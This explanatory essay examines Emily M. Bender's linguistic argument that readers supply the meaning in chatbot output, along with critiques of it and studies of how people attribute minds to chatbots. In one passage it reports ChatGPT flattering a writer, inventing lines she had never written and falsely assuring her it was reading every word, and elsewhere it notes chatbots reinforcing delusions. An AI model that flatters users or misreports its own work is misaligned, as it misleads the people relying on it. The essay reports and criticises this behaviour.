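# Emily M. Bender on how people make meaning from machine-generated text, and who is accountable for it

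## Bender's starting point: conversation is something people do together

Emily M. Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington. Outside her field she is best known as a critic of language models, programs trained to predict what text is likely to come next and used in chatbots. Bender calls their output synthetic text, meaning that no person wrote it. She argues that readers cannot help imagining a mind behind fluent text, and that because a language model means nothing by its output, they supply the meaning themselves. She concludes that synthetic text is risky and that no one is accountable for its content.

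Bender's training is in grammar. According to her *Curriculum Vitae*, she took her doctorate at Stanford in 2000 with a dissertation on how speakers of African American Vernacular English leave out forms of the verb "to be". She then worked on the English Resource Grammar, a large computer grammar of English that linguists write by hand, and on the Grammar Matrix, a starter kit for building such grammars for other languages. In 2024 she gave the presidential address of the Association for Computational Linguistics. She has spent much of her career studying how much meaning a computer can get from grammar, and she has long held that it can get part of it.

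The best-known version of Bender's case about machines is in two papers, one written with Alexander Koller in 2020 and one on "stochastic parrots" from 2021. She explains the part about people most clearly in a lecture, *Meaning making with artificial interlocutors and risks of language technology* (2021). (An interlocutor is a partner in conversation.) She had given it about a dozen times by October 2024, including in Edinburgh in August 2021. The slides from Lugano (April 2024) and Irvine (May 2024) repeat the linguistics from the Edinburgh slides almost word for word, with ChatGPT replacing the older model GPT-3.

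Bender opens and closes the talk with the same few lines. Humans are remarkably quick to make meaning of the language they encounter and to imagine the mind behind it. Artificial agents have at best a limited capacity for communicative intent (what a speaker is trying to get a hearer to understand or do by saying something), and some language systems have none. Anyone who wants to reduce the risks of language technology has to recognize and account for this, and should not take advantage of it. Her abstract for a 2023 delivery of the talk at the Basque Center for Language Technology describes a conversation in which one party has little or no access to meaning and "all of the interpretative work rests with the other".

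These slides give most steps only a line and a citation. Bender's website links to recordings of the Edinburgh and Basque lectures on its page *Videos, Slides, Posters and Blogs*. She also worked through many of the same steps at greater length in a tutorial for computer scientists, *100 Things You Always Wanted to Know about Semantics & Pragmatics* (2018), which grew out of a textbook she was writing with Alex Lascarides of the University of Edinburgh.

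### What words and grammar leave open

Bender starts the talk with an example from the linguists Michael Halliday and Barbara Partee, a sign that reads "Dogs must be carried". Stressing "carried" makes it a rule for dog owners, while stressing "dogs" makes it mean that everyone must carry a dog. A character on Bender's slide takes it the second way and complains that no one had mentioned bringing a dog. Print doesn't show stress, and most people settle on the sensible reading without noticing the other.

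Bender next gives a sentence in Japanese, roughly "According to the teacher, girls like Pokémon more than boys do." Bender glosses the individual words (teacher, boy, girl, Pokémon, like) and then adds the grammatical markers, which show who likes Pokémon more. Someone who knows the words and markers can work out the sentence's standing meaning, the conventional meaning that its words and grammar give it, whoever utters it. Bender then asks what the speaker means by uttering it, which the glosses don't help answer.

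The second is speaker meaning, which is what a particular person means by uttering a sentence on a particular occasion. In *How do we get to general purpose NLU?*, a talk on natural language understanding, Bender (2019) illustrated how it differs from standing meaning with a Malayalam sentence that translates as "One language is never enough". She imagined someone uttering it at a tourist market, after a long trip, or while maintaining old computer code. The standing meaning is the same in all three settings. She didn't explain what each speaker would mean, but presumably the tourist lacks a word and the programmer is complaining about a system written in several programming languages.

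The distinction between sentence meaning and speaker meaning is a conventional one. The philosophers W. V. Quine and Paul Grice drew it in the 1960s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses much the same distinction to separate semantics, which covers what someone literally says, from pragmatics, which covers what they convey and do by saying it. Bender was already telling engineers in *Computing Meaning* (2013) that conventional sentence meaning is only one clue to speaker meaning, so she did not adopt the distinction to exclude chatbots. Bender, Flickinger and colleagues (2015) gave the technical version in *Layers of Interpretation*. They argued that sentence meaning is compositional, which means that it is determined by the sentence's parts and how they combine, so a computer grammar can derive it. Speaker meaning is not compositional, because it also depends on the speaker's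 goals, on common sense and on what the parties assume about each other.

On Grice's account of speaker meaning, a person means something by an utterance when they intend to produce some effect in a hearer and intend the hearer to get there by recognizing that intention. A course text, *Speech Act*, illustrates this with an example that doesn't need words. Someone who simply fetches an overcoat from the closet means nothing by it. But if two people have been arguing about the weather, and one of them marches to the closet, holds the other's stare and puts the coat on with a flourish, that person plausibly means that it is raining, because they are openly displaying an attitude and making it clear that they intend to.

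The full theory requires speakers to have intentions about whether other people recognize their intentions. A two-year-old who asks for milk surely means something, but it is doubtful that a two-year-old has such intentions. Bender's argument depends only on the weaker claim that someone is behind an ordinary utterance, trying to communicate something.

### What B said about the umbrella

In the talk, Bender writes that standing meaning, together with common sense and coherence relations, gives public commitments. These are what a speaker is on record as having said and can be held to, unlike the speaker's intentions, which are private. Coherence relations are the links, such as explanation or contrast, that hearers assume between one utterance and the next.

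The 2018 tutorial illustrates this step with an example from the computer scientist Jerry Hobbs. Someone says that John can open Bill's safe, and adds, "He knows the combination." Hearers take "he" to be John. If the speaker instead adds, "He should change the combination", they take "he" to be Bill. Grammatically, "he" could be either man in both sentences. Hearers work out which man is meant by assuming that the second sentence is related to the first, and by knowing that a combination opens a safe and that changing it fixes a security breach. The speaker never says "because", but Bender, following Lascarides and the linguist Nicholas Asher, says that people are publicly committed to such unspoken links as well as to their words.

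Her main example is a short exchange between two speakers, A and B, from Bender and Lascarides's *Linguistic Fundamentals for Natural Language Processing II* (2019). A wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks B whether it is raining. B says yes. A concludes that B thinks A should take the umbrella, and B replies, "I didn't say that."

B's first answer is the single word "yes", whose standing meaning is only that it affirms whatever was asked. As an answer to A's question, though, it commits B to the claim that it is raining, even though B hasn't said the word "raining". In the tutorial, Bender tests this with a variant in which A points out that it is perfectly dry outside and accuses B of lying, and B protests that they never said it was raining. Bender puts a "#" in front of that protest, the mark linguists use for an utterance that does not work in its context.

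A's conclusion about the umbrella, by contrast, is a reasonable guess about B's private opinion. A had brought up the umbrella, and a helpful person who then confirms the rain probably thinks the umbrella is a good idea. But B never put that opinion on record, so B can fairly reply "I didn't say that." This holds even if B does think A should take the umbrella, since the denial concerns only what B said.

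In the talk, Bender classes this last step as a perlocutionary consequence, a further effect that an utterance has on its hearer, such as a belief, a fear or an action. The philosopher J. L. Austin introduced the term; in the tutorial's example, a smoker hears that smoking is bad for your health and resolves to quit. The talk is looser here than the tutorial, where Bender warned that Austin's scheme cuts across her three levels of meaning. A's inference about B's mind is distinct from its effect on A, who now believes that B recommends the umbrella and may carry it around all day. B can deny recommending it, but the denial does not by itself undo what A has come to believe or has already done. An effect can also follow without any deniable inference, as when A hears that it is raining and stays home.

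Bender also treats intent and commitment as nearly the same. In the 2019 slides she described a speaker's communicative intent as what they are publicly committed to, plus further inferences that they could plausibly deny. The two usually coincide, but they differ when someone says "Tuesday" and means Thursday. The speaker intended Thursday but is publicly committed to Tuesday, and friends who turn up on Tuesday can fairly complain. Bender says in the talk that people whose public commitments turn out false are either lying or misinformed, though someone who makes a slip of the tongue is neither. Among people this gap is minor, since the speaker can usually correct the slip right away, but it does mean that a commitment can attach to words that nobody intended.

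### Two people, one activity

Bender draws on the psychologist Herbert Clark, whose book *Using Language* (1996) treats conversation as a joint activity. She rejects the idea that a speaker simply broadcasts to a passive hearer. The usual comparison is to waltzing, where each dancer performs their own steps while adjusting to the other, and the steps only make sense as part of what the two do together.

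The umbrella exchange fits this well. B's "yes" means almost nothing without A's question. A then offers an interpretation for B to accept or reject, and B rejects it. They have a misunderstanding and clear it up within four short turns.

Common ground makes this possible. It is what the parties to a conversation believe they share and build on as they talk. A and B both assume that umbrellas keep off rain and that they are discussing the weather here and now, so neither has to say so. Common ground differs from public commitment. In the variant where A calls B a liar, B is publicly committed to the claim that it is raining, but A rejects the claim, so it never becomes common ground. Claims can also enter the common ground without anyone asserting them. If A asks when the rain will stop and B says "around five", both now treat it as settled that it is raining. Bender likewise argues that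 anyone who answers a question based on a false assumption implicitly accepts that assumption into the common ground.

Two people can have the same information without sharing it in this sense. Bender's slide on Dare Baldwin, a developmental psychologist who wrote in 1995 about the link between joint attention and language, is headed "Communication as intersubjective awareness". Two strangers watching the same bird attend to it jointly only when each is aware that the other is watching it too. An example from the 2018 tutorial shows how joint attention helps a listener work out what someone means. A speaker, say a father, nods at a scratch on the wall and mentions that he has sent his daughter Rose to her room. A listener who follows the nod concludes that Rose made the scratch. If the father gives the same nod but says that he tried to move furniture today, the listener concludes that he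 made it.

Bender points to children's language learning as evidence that this kind of sharing is fundamental. In a 2019 talk at Google, she cited the psychologists Jerome Bruner, Michael Tomasello and Patricia Kuhl, and said that early language acquisition depends on joint attention. Even learning the sounds of a language takes social engagement, she said, and exposure through television or radio alone is not enough. These findings concern how people first learn language. They are weaker support for the idea that every later use of language is joint, since adults might be able to exercise alone a skill that children can only learn with others. Bender is careful on this point in the talk, where she calls face-to-face conversation in small groups the most studied form of communication and "probably the most basic".

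### Reading, when the author is not there

Text poses an obvious difficulty for an account built on conversation, because the author of a letter or a manual isn't there to take part and may be dead. Bender answers that people also communicate across time and space, and apply the same skills when they do. She quotes the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur, who wrote in 1973 that in a written text the tie between speaker and discourse is "not abolished, but distended and complicated".

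The quotation partly supports Bender. She uses it to say that readers keep an author in mind, and Ricoeur did hold that no one can conceive of a text without an author. But in the same essay he argued that writing frees a text from its author's intention, so that what the text means is no longer the same as what its author meant. A reader persuaded by that argument could say that a text has a meaning worth interpreting whatever its author had in mind.

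Readers cannot use repair, the process in which a listener who is unsure what they heard says "Huh?" or "You mean the blue one?" and the speaker helps. Bender contrasts reading with conversation by citing a 2015 paper in which Mark Dingemanse and colleagues described general principles of repair. B could correct A's wrong guess about the umbrella on the spot, but an author cannot do this for a reader, and the reader cannot check a guess with the author. Bender claims that readers still project a model of the author's mind. A traveller in front of the dog sign cannot ask which reading is right, so she considers what the people who put it up could want from passengers, and picks up her dog.

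Bender's evidence for this, in the linguistics part of the talk, is thin. She notes that researchers have linked children's reading comprehension to their progress in theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want, and cites two papers, including "Theory of mind: a hidden factor in reading comprehension?" But one would expect that link whether readers model authors or only characters. Children's stories are full of people who want things and hold false beliefs, and a child who follows them easily will do well on a comprehension test even without thinking about the writer.

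## Whether a machine can mean what it outputs

Someone put up the dog sign, so it makes sense for a traveller to wonder what its author wanted. In the second part of the talk, Bender turns to words produced by machines. For each of a series of cases, she asks whose communicative intent the output carries and what intent the device can recognize in its user.

Bender says the sign has no intent of its own, since it is a piece of metal with no moving parts. It represents the intent of whoever put it up and cannot recognize intent. A calculator can do sums its makers never thought of, but Bender still treats it as representing people's intent to give accurate answers under a system of rules. She grants it a limited ability to recognize intent, because it responds to a single wish, to know what an expression evaluates to.

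Bender's next example is a flight-booking dialogue system of a kind that dates from around 1990. It prompts the user for the details needed to search its database, such as a city or a date, and then lists the flights that match. Bender describes both steps as intents, presumably those of the designers, who chose what to ask and what to report. The system can recognize only requests that correspond to actions it can take.

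ELIZA, the program Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into follow-up questions. Bender tentatively suggests that the intent here was to output engaging, on-topic text. She calls this tenuous and too far from what the text conventionally means. For example, when ELIZA printed a question about someone's mother, Weizenbaum was not asking about her. Bender does not say what ELIZA could recognize, though simple pattern-matching would allow it to recognize very little.

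For a language model used as a chatbot, Bender finds at most an intent to keep people engaged or to provide a plausible continuation, with no commitment to the content. She also says the model cannot recognize a user's intent.

Bender distinguishes chatbots from the flight system by what their makers decided. The flight system's designers chose how a database row would be turned into a sentence, so when the screen shows a 9:40 departure, they meant it to report one. Weizenbaum at least wrote ELIZA's patterns by hand. ChatGPT's engineers wanted plausible text, but none of them decided what it should tell a particular user. The philosophers Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, disagree with Bender about much else but accept this contrast. They argue that a bank's form letter gets its meaning from its design, whereas no designer chose what "that"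 refers to in a chatbot's reply.

Bender's conclusion about recognition is harder to accept as it stands, because it ranks ChatGPT below a pocket calculator. Her reasons come from earlier work.

### The octopus on the telegraph line

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as a relation, M ⊆ E × I. E is the set of expressions in a language, I is the set of communicative intents, and M contains the pairs (e, i) in which someone can use e to evoke i. To understand an expression is to get from e to i. A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs expressions with their standing meanings, s. As in the talk, standing meaning is only an intermediate step, and the listener gets from e to s and then from s to i.

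Bender and Koller define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings. Its training data therefore contain only linguistic expressions, without the speakers' intents or the things in the world that the words are about. Bender and Koller conclude that the model can learn neither the conventional meanings of expressions nor what speakers intend to communicate by using them, however much text it gets.

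They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages over an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how B will answer A. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

Small talk goes well, because a friendly reply only has to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. O doesn't know what a coconut is, but B used to answer similar-looking messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A may well be satisfied, but only because A supplies all of the reply's meaning. When a bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and begs for a way to make a weapon, O fails. Bender and Koller put a similar plea to GPT-2, a language model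 from 2019, and it returned "You're not going to get away with this!"

Bender and Koller draw two conclusions from the story. The first is that O's replies will sooner or later go wrong. They argue that people keep forming new intents about a changing world, so O would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. That doesn't follow if O can learn general rules from the messages, and current chatbots, unlike GPT-2 in their example, give sensible advice about bears and sticks. The second conclusion is that O would mean nothing even if every reply were perfect, because O has no intent that connects the words to coconuts or bears. Better replies can neither support nor refute this conclusion.

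The argument also covers less than people often assume. Bender and Koller exempt systems whose training data go beyond form, and they list photographs and dialogues marked for whether the communication succeeded among the data that could help. Developers now tune chatbots on human ratings of their replies, which looks a lot like training on those marked dialogues. Stone and Stojnić caution that the ratings reflect what crowd workers prefer overall, which mixes up understanding with liking to be flattered. Still, a program trained this way is no longer the pure string predictor of the 2020 argument.

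In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues made the broader claim that a language model's text is not grounded in communicative intent, in any model of the world, or in any model of the reader's state of mind. They called such a model a stochastic parrot (stochastic means governed by chance) because, in their description, it stitches together linguistic forms according to probabilities and "without any reference to meaning". They argued that if one side of an exchange has no meaning, the meaning the other side finds in it is an illusion. But a program could lack communicative intent and still encode a good deal about the world or its reader, so the claims about intent, the world and the reader need separate evidence.

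### Does meaning need an intent?

Stone and Stojnić set out three claims that cannot all be true:

1. What chatbots output is meaningful.
2. Output is meaningful only if whatever produced it has communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

They read Bender and her co-authors as giving up the first. Stone and Stojnić give up the second. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever give up the third, and hold that ChatGPT is a full linguistic agent with beliefs and desires.

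They defend the first claim with an exchange that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025. She had asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It produced warm praise for the essays, lines she had never written and, when she grew suspicious, an assurance that it was reading every word. A critic who calls that assurance false is treating it as meaningful, since meaningless marks can't be false. Bender does this too, in a slide saying that a New York City chatbot for legal questions "gave out false information".

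A critic could avoid the difficulty by saying only that the text leads readers to false conclusions. Stone and Stojnić call this cumbersome, and warn that the same reasoning would make the meaning of much human speech an illusion. In their example, a doctor wants a patient called Mary to have her medication at six. His watch reads four, so he points at Room 9 and tells the nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But the watch stopped an hour ago, and Mary has swapped rooms with Jane. The nurse medicates Jane at seven, and can fairly claim to have followed instructions. The doctor's words expressed an instruction he never intended to give. Similarly, a quiz contestant who means to say "cats" but says that rats belong to the cat family has said something false, and loses the point.

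These cases show that words can carry a meaning their speaker didn't intend on that occasion, but not that words could mean anything if no one had ever intended anything. The doctor was trying to tell the nurse something, while a chatbot, if the third claim is right, is not trying to tell anyone anything. Stone and Stojnić argue that a chatbot's words can still have meaning because of their history. Ripples in the sand that happen to spell "Spain" are not a word, because nothing connects them to people's use of the word. A language model's "Spain" is connected to that use, since the model picked up the word from text in which people used it. They compare the model to a chess program, whose output counts as moves in chess even though the program does not intend to follow the rules.

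Words like "she" and "that" are harder, because most philosophers think the speaker's intention decides what they refer to. Stone and Stojnić reply that the rules of the language decide what they refer to. One of their examples is "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People hear a mistake, as if "her" had to refer to Reagan, even though Thatcher would make sense and is plainly who the speaker meant. The claim that rules decide reference in these cases is the most disputed part of their argument. If it is wrong, a chatbot's "Madrid is the capital of Spain" could still be true, but the "it" in its "it's a stunning piece" might not refer to anything definite.

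Bender has to resist less of this than it seems. In the octopus story, Bender and Koller say that A builds "the conventional meaning English associates with O's utterances", and so concede that English gives those utterances a meaning. Stone and Stojnić claim only that the sentences mean something, not that the chatbot means them. They think chatbots probably lack communicative intentions, because training rewards particular texts and not the expression of any particular proposition. Both sides can agree that the sentence about reading every word was false and that ChatGPT did not mean it. But Bender would have to give up the stronger 2021 claim that the meaning readers find is an illusion, since the sentences do have meaning and the illusion is that someone meant it.

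Stone and Stojnić don't think truth would be enough to fix chatbots. They say that even if ChatGPT really did read as an editor does and found Guinzburg's work stunning, its over-the-top flattery would still be wrong. Guinzburg's chatbot also offered, unasked, to write her query letter. Nothing in the offer was false, but they object to it as a device for keeping her on the site.

### What a model encodes about its user

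The claim that language models have no model of the reader's state of mind is easier to test than the claim about intent. Jacob Andreas conjectured in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that a program trained to predict text comes to represent the agent that produced the text. This is plausible because it is easier to guess what someone will write next if you know what they are trying to do.

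In *They Infer What You Meant* (July 2026), the independent researcher Kwon tested a version of this on open models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect. Kwon wrote pairs of messages in which someone shares a thing they have made. The messages in each pair opened differently but ended identically, for example "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." In one opening the sender was proud and rarely shared anything, and in the other the sender asked for blunt criticism. Kwon then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell which response the sender wanted from the model's internal activations just before it began its reply.

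The probe might merely pick up telltale words, so Kwon used eight wordings of each intent, trained the probe on seven and tested it on the eighth. A classifier given only the words scored 48 percent, no better than chance. The probe scored 100 percent on six models from four model families, and 99 percent on a larger one with 32 billion parameters. It did almost as well on two models that had not yet been trained as assistants, which fits Andreas's conjecture.

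In a harder version, the sender never stated a preference. The object was either a birthday present for their mother, which suggests they want it admired, or going into a portfolio, which suggests they want it checked. Across the six models, the probe was right 87 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the words alone.

The models' replies often did not reflect what the models encoded. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, offered feedback to about a third of the people who only wanted recognition. When Kwon added the direction associated with that intent to the model's activations as it generated a reply, the share of replies without such feedback rose from 65 to 98 percent. Random changes of the same size did not have this effect, so it was specific to that direction. But only three of the six models gave unwanted feedback often enough to leave much to correct, and in two of those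 the same intervention also suppressed most of the feedback that other users had asked for.

Most of Kwon's messages were templates, and Kwon wrote the 23 more natural ones. The main results concern a choice between two intents. With a different pair, wanting support or wanting help, the probe still beat the word classifier (71 to 86 percent against 57), but adding the direction worked no better than adding random directions. A probe can also find information that a model doesn't use.

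Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with Bender's unqualified no. She credits a calculator with limited recognition because it responds to one kind of wish. By that standard, a model also has limited recognition if it encodes which of two responses a person wants and its replies change when a researcher alters that encoding. Bender could answer, as she and Koller did in 2020, that such models learn only a reflection of meaning in linguistic form. She would then have to explain why a calculator's response to keystrokes is better evidence of recognition. None of this bears on whether a model has a communicative intent of its own, since Kwon studied the sender's intent.

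### Bender's replies in 2026

In *🎯🦜* (2026), Salvaggio called the stochastic parrot an "increasingly contested analogy". A LessWrong post, *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, attributes the dispute to the lack of a clear definition, and finds the critique refuted on some readings and still valid on others. Bender answered her critics in a May 2026 Medium essay, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*. She wrote that "stochastic parrot" is a description and not a hypothesis, and allowed that models trained on both images and text may have a very thin understanding.

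The first reply works if the phrase describes only a procedure, picking likely continuations, because no achievement can show that a program doesn't follow the procedure it follows. But then the phrase doesn't describe what the program can't do, and Bender has used it to claim more than that. In WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us, but they lack fundamental qualities*, she called it a way "to make vivid the notion that these systems are not understanding". Describing how a system picks the next word doesn't settle whether it understands or has a model of its reader. In their 2020 paper, Bender and Koller also made predictions and named a result that would seem to contradict them: translation as accurate as that of the best supervised systems, from a model trained only on separate texts in the two languages.

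Bender's concession about images departs little from her 2020 argument, which already allowed that pictures paired with text could teach a model some meaning. But it makes understanding a matter of degree, so she needs to say what would make a model's understanding less thin. Bender and Koller conceded that unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with the outputs it should give, provide partial grounding, at least for a learner that its developers have equipped to interpret them. Models working as agents now routinely get similar feedback when they run programs, see what fails and try again.

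Models have also proved open conjectures, and those proofs can't have been copied from B's old messages. Bender and Koller's argument covers mathematics too, because they said that communicative intents can be about abstract worlds as well as physical ones. A new proof is strong evidence against the expectation that a system trained on form will fail on problems that demand real reasoning, but it is not evidence that the system meant to tell anyone anything, because a proof is valid whatever its author intended.

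*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* reports that Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the 2021 paper, distinguishes language models from the larger AI systems built around them, which she says are not stochastic parrots. That distinction preserves the phrase as a description of language models but leaves open whether the larger systems can have communicative intent. Stone and Stojnić doubt that they can, partly because an intention commits its owner to one course of action and rules out others, and they see no clear sign of that in how chatbots choose text. An agent that adopts a plan and sticks to it for hours seems a better candidate for having intentions. But neither Bender's replies nor Kwon's probes establish whether such an agent ever writes a message to change what a reader believes by getting the reader to recognize that aim.

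### "Aren't people just stochastic parrots too?"

Bender says people often ask her, on Twitter and by email, some version of "How do I know that you aren't just reflecting back patterns of language use?" She calls the question inherently dehumanizing. She argues that the people asking surely perceive their own agency when they speak, so they are casting doubt on whether she has the same agency. In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of ‘AI’* (2024), she wrote that she no longer has conversations with people who won't take her humanity as an axiom.

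In that paper she defines dehumanization as failing to perceive another person as fully human, acting in a way that expresses or implies this, or being subjected to such acts. Being fully human includes having an inner life and a point of view equal to anyone else's. Telling Bender that there may be nothing behind her words fits the definition well, and she is entitled to walk away from someone who says it. The definition fits less well when a person says the same of everyone, including themselves, because they are not claiming an inner life that they deny to her.

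Even where the charge is fair, it doesn't show that the claim is false. A demeaning claim about people can still be true, and only evidence about people can settle whether it is. Bender has that evidence in the research on joint attention and conversation that she starts from. Stone and Stojnić distinguish how speakers choose words from what they want to talk about. Psychologists' models of speech production describe word choice as largely automatic and unconscious, with related words competing until one is selected, which is how a speaker can say "bat" for "racket". This resembles what a language model does, but the speaker still wanted to talk about a racket, so the resemblance gives no reason to think that people mean nothing.

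Another version of the question assumes that Bender, like other people, means what she says. It argues that a description of neurons firing would not mention meaning either, so a description of a program picking likely words cannot by itself show that the program means nothing. Calling this argument dehumanizing does not answer it, because it depends on people meaning what they say. To answer it, Bender has to identify something that people have, such as an intent or a connection between words and the world, and show that the program lacks it.

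## Why readers imagine a mind, and what that does to them

In *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, a lecture at Harvey Mudd College, Bender (2024) explains in four steps why so many people read a language model's output as if someone meant it, even if the model means nothing by it. The model calculates which words are likely to come next. Developers design the system to output continuations that human raters are likely to score highly. They put it in a chat window, where plausible words look like a turn in a conversation. Finally, people who know a language "can't help but make sense of text" in it, and they do so by imagining a mind behind the text.

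Companies control the first three steps. *I Am the One and Only, Your Cyber BFF* (Cheng, DeVrio and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the use of ratings in particular, because developers collect people's preferences without considering whether a reply that is appropriate from a person is also appropriate from a machine. A warm remark can therefore be rated highly even though no one is expressing warmth.

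Bender described the reader's part more fully in an interview, Carnegie Council's *Linguistics, Automated Systems, & the Power of AI, with Emily M. Bender* (2024). She said that to interpret ChatGPT's text, people have to imagine a mind, as they do with any text, and then remember that there isn't one. She called that last step "difficult", which leaves open that some people will manage it.

### Triangles and a therapist

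Bender's main evidence for the reflex is a 1944 experiment by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel. They showed students a short silent film in which two triangles and a small circle move in and around a box with a flap that opens like a door. They asked one group to write down what happened, and almost everyone in it told a story about characters, often with the large triangle as a bully. Bender then borrows an argument from Margaret Mitchell, her co-author on the stochastic parrots paper, that if people interpret mere shapes this much, they will interpret language even more.

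The film supports Mitchell's inference less than it seems to. Heider and Simmel choreographed the shapes, so viewers who saw a fight were seeing something the filmmakers had put there. And a student who writes that the triangle is angry doesn't believe that triangles have feelings. A systematic review summarized in *The Embodied Hijack* (2026) is better evidence. In the review, users consistently ascribed beliefs and goals to artificial systems that they acknowledged had none, most robustly when the system produced language and responded to their input.

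Joseph Weizenbaum had seen something similar with ELIZA, his program that imitated a psychotherapist. In a 1976 book, he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. He was struck by how readily users credited ELIZA with understanding, and *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) quotes his description of this as "powerful delusional thinking". That seems too strong for the secretary, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary, and they don't think the diary understands them.

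### How many people see a mind in a chatbot

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. The researchers told participants that they were talking to a chatbot and instructed the model not to claim human characteristics. Even so, 68 percent of participants rated it somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75 percent chose one of the top two points on a five-point scale for "conscious".

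Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, found 410 American adults much less willing to attribute consciousness to ChatGPT. Participants rated its capacity for conscious experience from 1 (clearly has none) to 100 (clearly has it). Although 57 percent answered above 1, the median was only 6. Most apparently thought ChatGPT was clever but probably felt nothing. The average rating across all participants was 59 for abilities such as reasoning and memory, and 12 for feelings such as fear and hope.

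The samples differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the questions. When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked people to explain in their own words what made the chatbot seem human or not, 32 percent mentioned the flow of the conversation and 23 percent how fast the chatbot replied. Fewer than 0.5 percent mentioned consciousness. Many people who chose "conscious" when the survey offered it probably hadn't been thinking about consciousness during the chat. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) accepts that some talk about chatbots having minds is fun or roleplay, but argues that a significant number of users may really mean it.

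The tendency also varies between countries and between individuals. In six of the ten countries, including Brazil, India and Nigeria, participants rated the chatbot an average of 3.98 out of 5 for being humanlike, compared with 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Emotional language and admissions of possible error make a chatbot seem more conscious on average, according to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* (2026). But *AI models as consciousness attributors* (2026) describes a survey in which the same cue made a chatbot seem more conscious to some respondents and less conscious to others.

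Readers don't inevitably believe that a chatbot has a mind, since 43 percent of Colombatto's participants gave the lowest rating available. Bender could reply that those people imagined a mind while reading and then discounted it. The surveys can't rule this out, because they recorded only what people concluded, not what happened as they read. Readers may well make sense of the words automatically, but what they then believe depends on who they are, what they are reading and how a researcher asks.

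### Whether a humanlike chatbot wins more trust

Bender worries about what these beliefs might lead people to do. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, with four versions of the chatbot and 2,400 people in six countries. The most humanlike version had a person's name and a human emoji, wrote informally, varied its response time and asked friendly follow-up questions. The least humanlike had a robot emoji and a neutral, factual style.

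The most humanlike version scored 0.39 points higher on the five-point humanlike scale, and people wrote more to it. Their ratings of its intelligence, competence and consciousness did not change significantly. Their trust did not change significantly either. In a game where they could entrust up to 100 points to the chatbot, they gave both versions about the same number. Because the researchers varied the design themselves, they can attribute the extra engagement to it. Their data are also strong evidence against any sizeable overall effect on trust in short, casual chats.

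The effects may differ between countries in ways the averages don't show. Brazilians reported more trust in the humanlike chatbot and more willingness to use it again. Japanese participants reported less of both when the chatbot had the humanlike name and style without the added warmth. These results are tentative because only about 100 people in each country used each version.

Colombatto and her colleagues asked whether people who see more of a mind in ChatGPT follow its advice more. Participants judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, then could change their answer after seeing one they believed was ChatGPT's but that really came from earlier participants. People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took the advice more often, while people who credited it with more feelings took it slightly less often. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism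 and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, found a partly different pattern across more than 2,000 interactions. Perceived warmth predicted both trust and how humanlike the model seemed, but perceived competence predicted only trust.

Colombatto's result is only a correlation, and people may rate ChatGPT as more intelligent because they already trust it. Still, "imagining a mind" can mean at least two things, imagining that the system feels and imagining that it knows. The second seems riskier for someone deciding whether to believe an answer.

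Imagined feelings may matter more for people who use chatbots as companions, and four minutes of talk about food is poor evidence about them. Bender wrote *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026) with Nanna Inie, a researcher at the IT University of Copenhagen who studies how people use AI. They write that frequent use of chatbots for simulated romance is "directly associated" with higher levels of depression and lower life satisfaction. This could be because the chatbots make people unhappy, because unhappy people seek them out, or both.

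"AI psychosis" is a popular term for cases in which a chatbot amplifies, validates or helps produce a conviction that something imaginary is real. A transcript can show that a chatbot's replies fed a delusion, but not whether the person would have become delusional without the chatbot. Bender and Inie make the more modest claim that imagining a mind is especially dangerous for people already prone to delusions. That is plausible, though Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* that researchers still don't know how attributions of mind arise in conversation. Their experiment used simulated users, so it can't settle the question for real people.

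### One correct answer and the next

Bender ends her talk by telling listeners not to be too impressed: "Just because that answer was correct doesn't mean the next one will be." Someone who can identify the colors of the letters on one neon sign can do the same for the next, so an onlooker can reasonably stop checking. A reader who imagines a person behind a chatbot will expect the same consistency from it and can easily forget Bender's warning.

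In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested how consistently 18 current models could answer 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right over repeated tries and close variants of a question.

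Some of that drop is arithmetic. A system that is right 97 percent of the time, with errors falling at random, gets four answers in a row right only about 89 percent of the time. The exam is also unusually hard for models, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong. Of the wrong answers, 73 percent concerned images, so the figures don't give an error rate for ordinary text questions to a chatbot.

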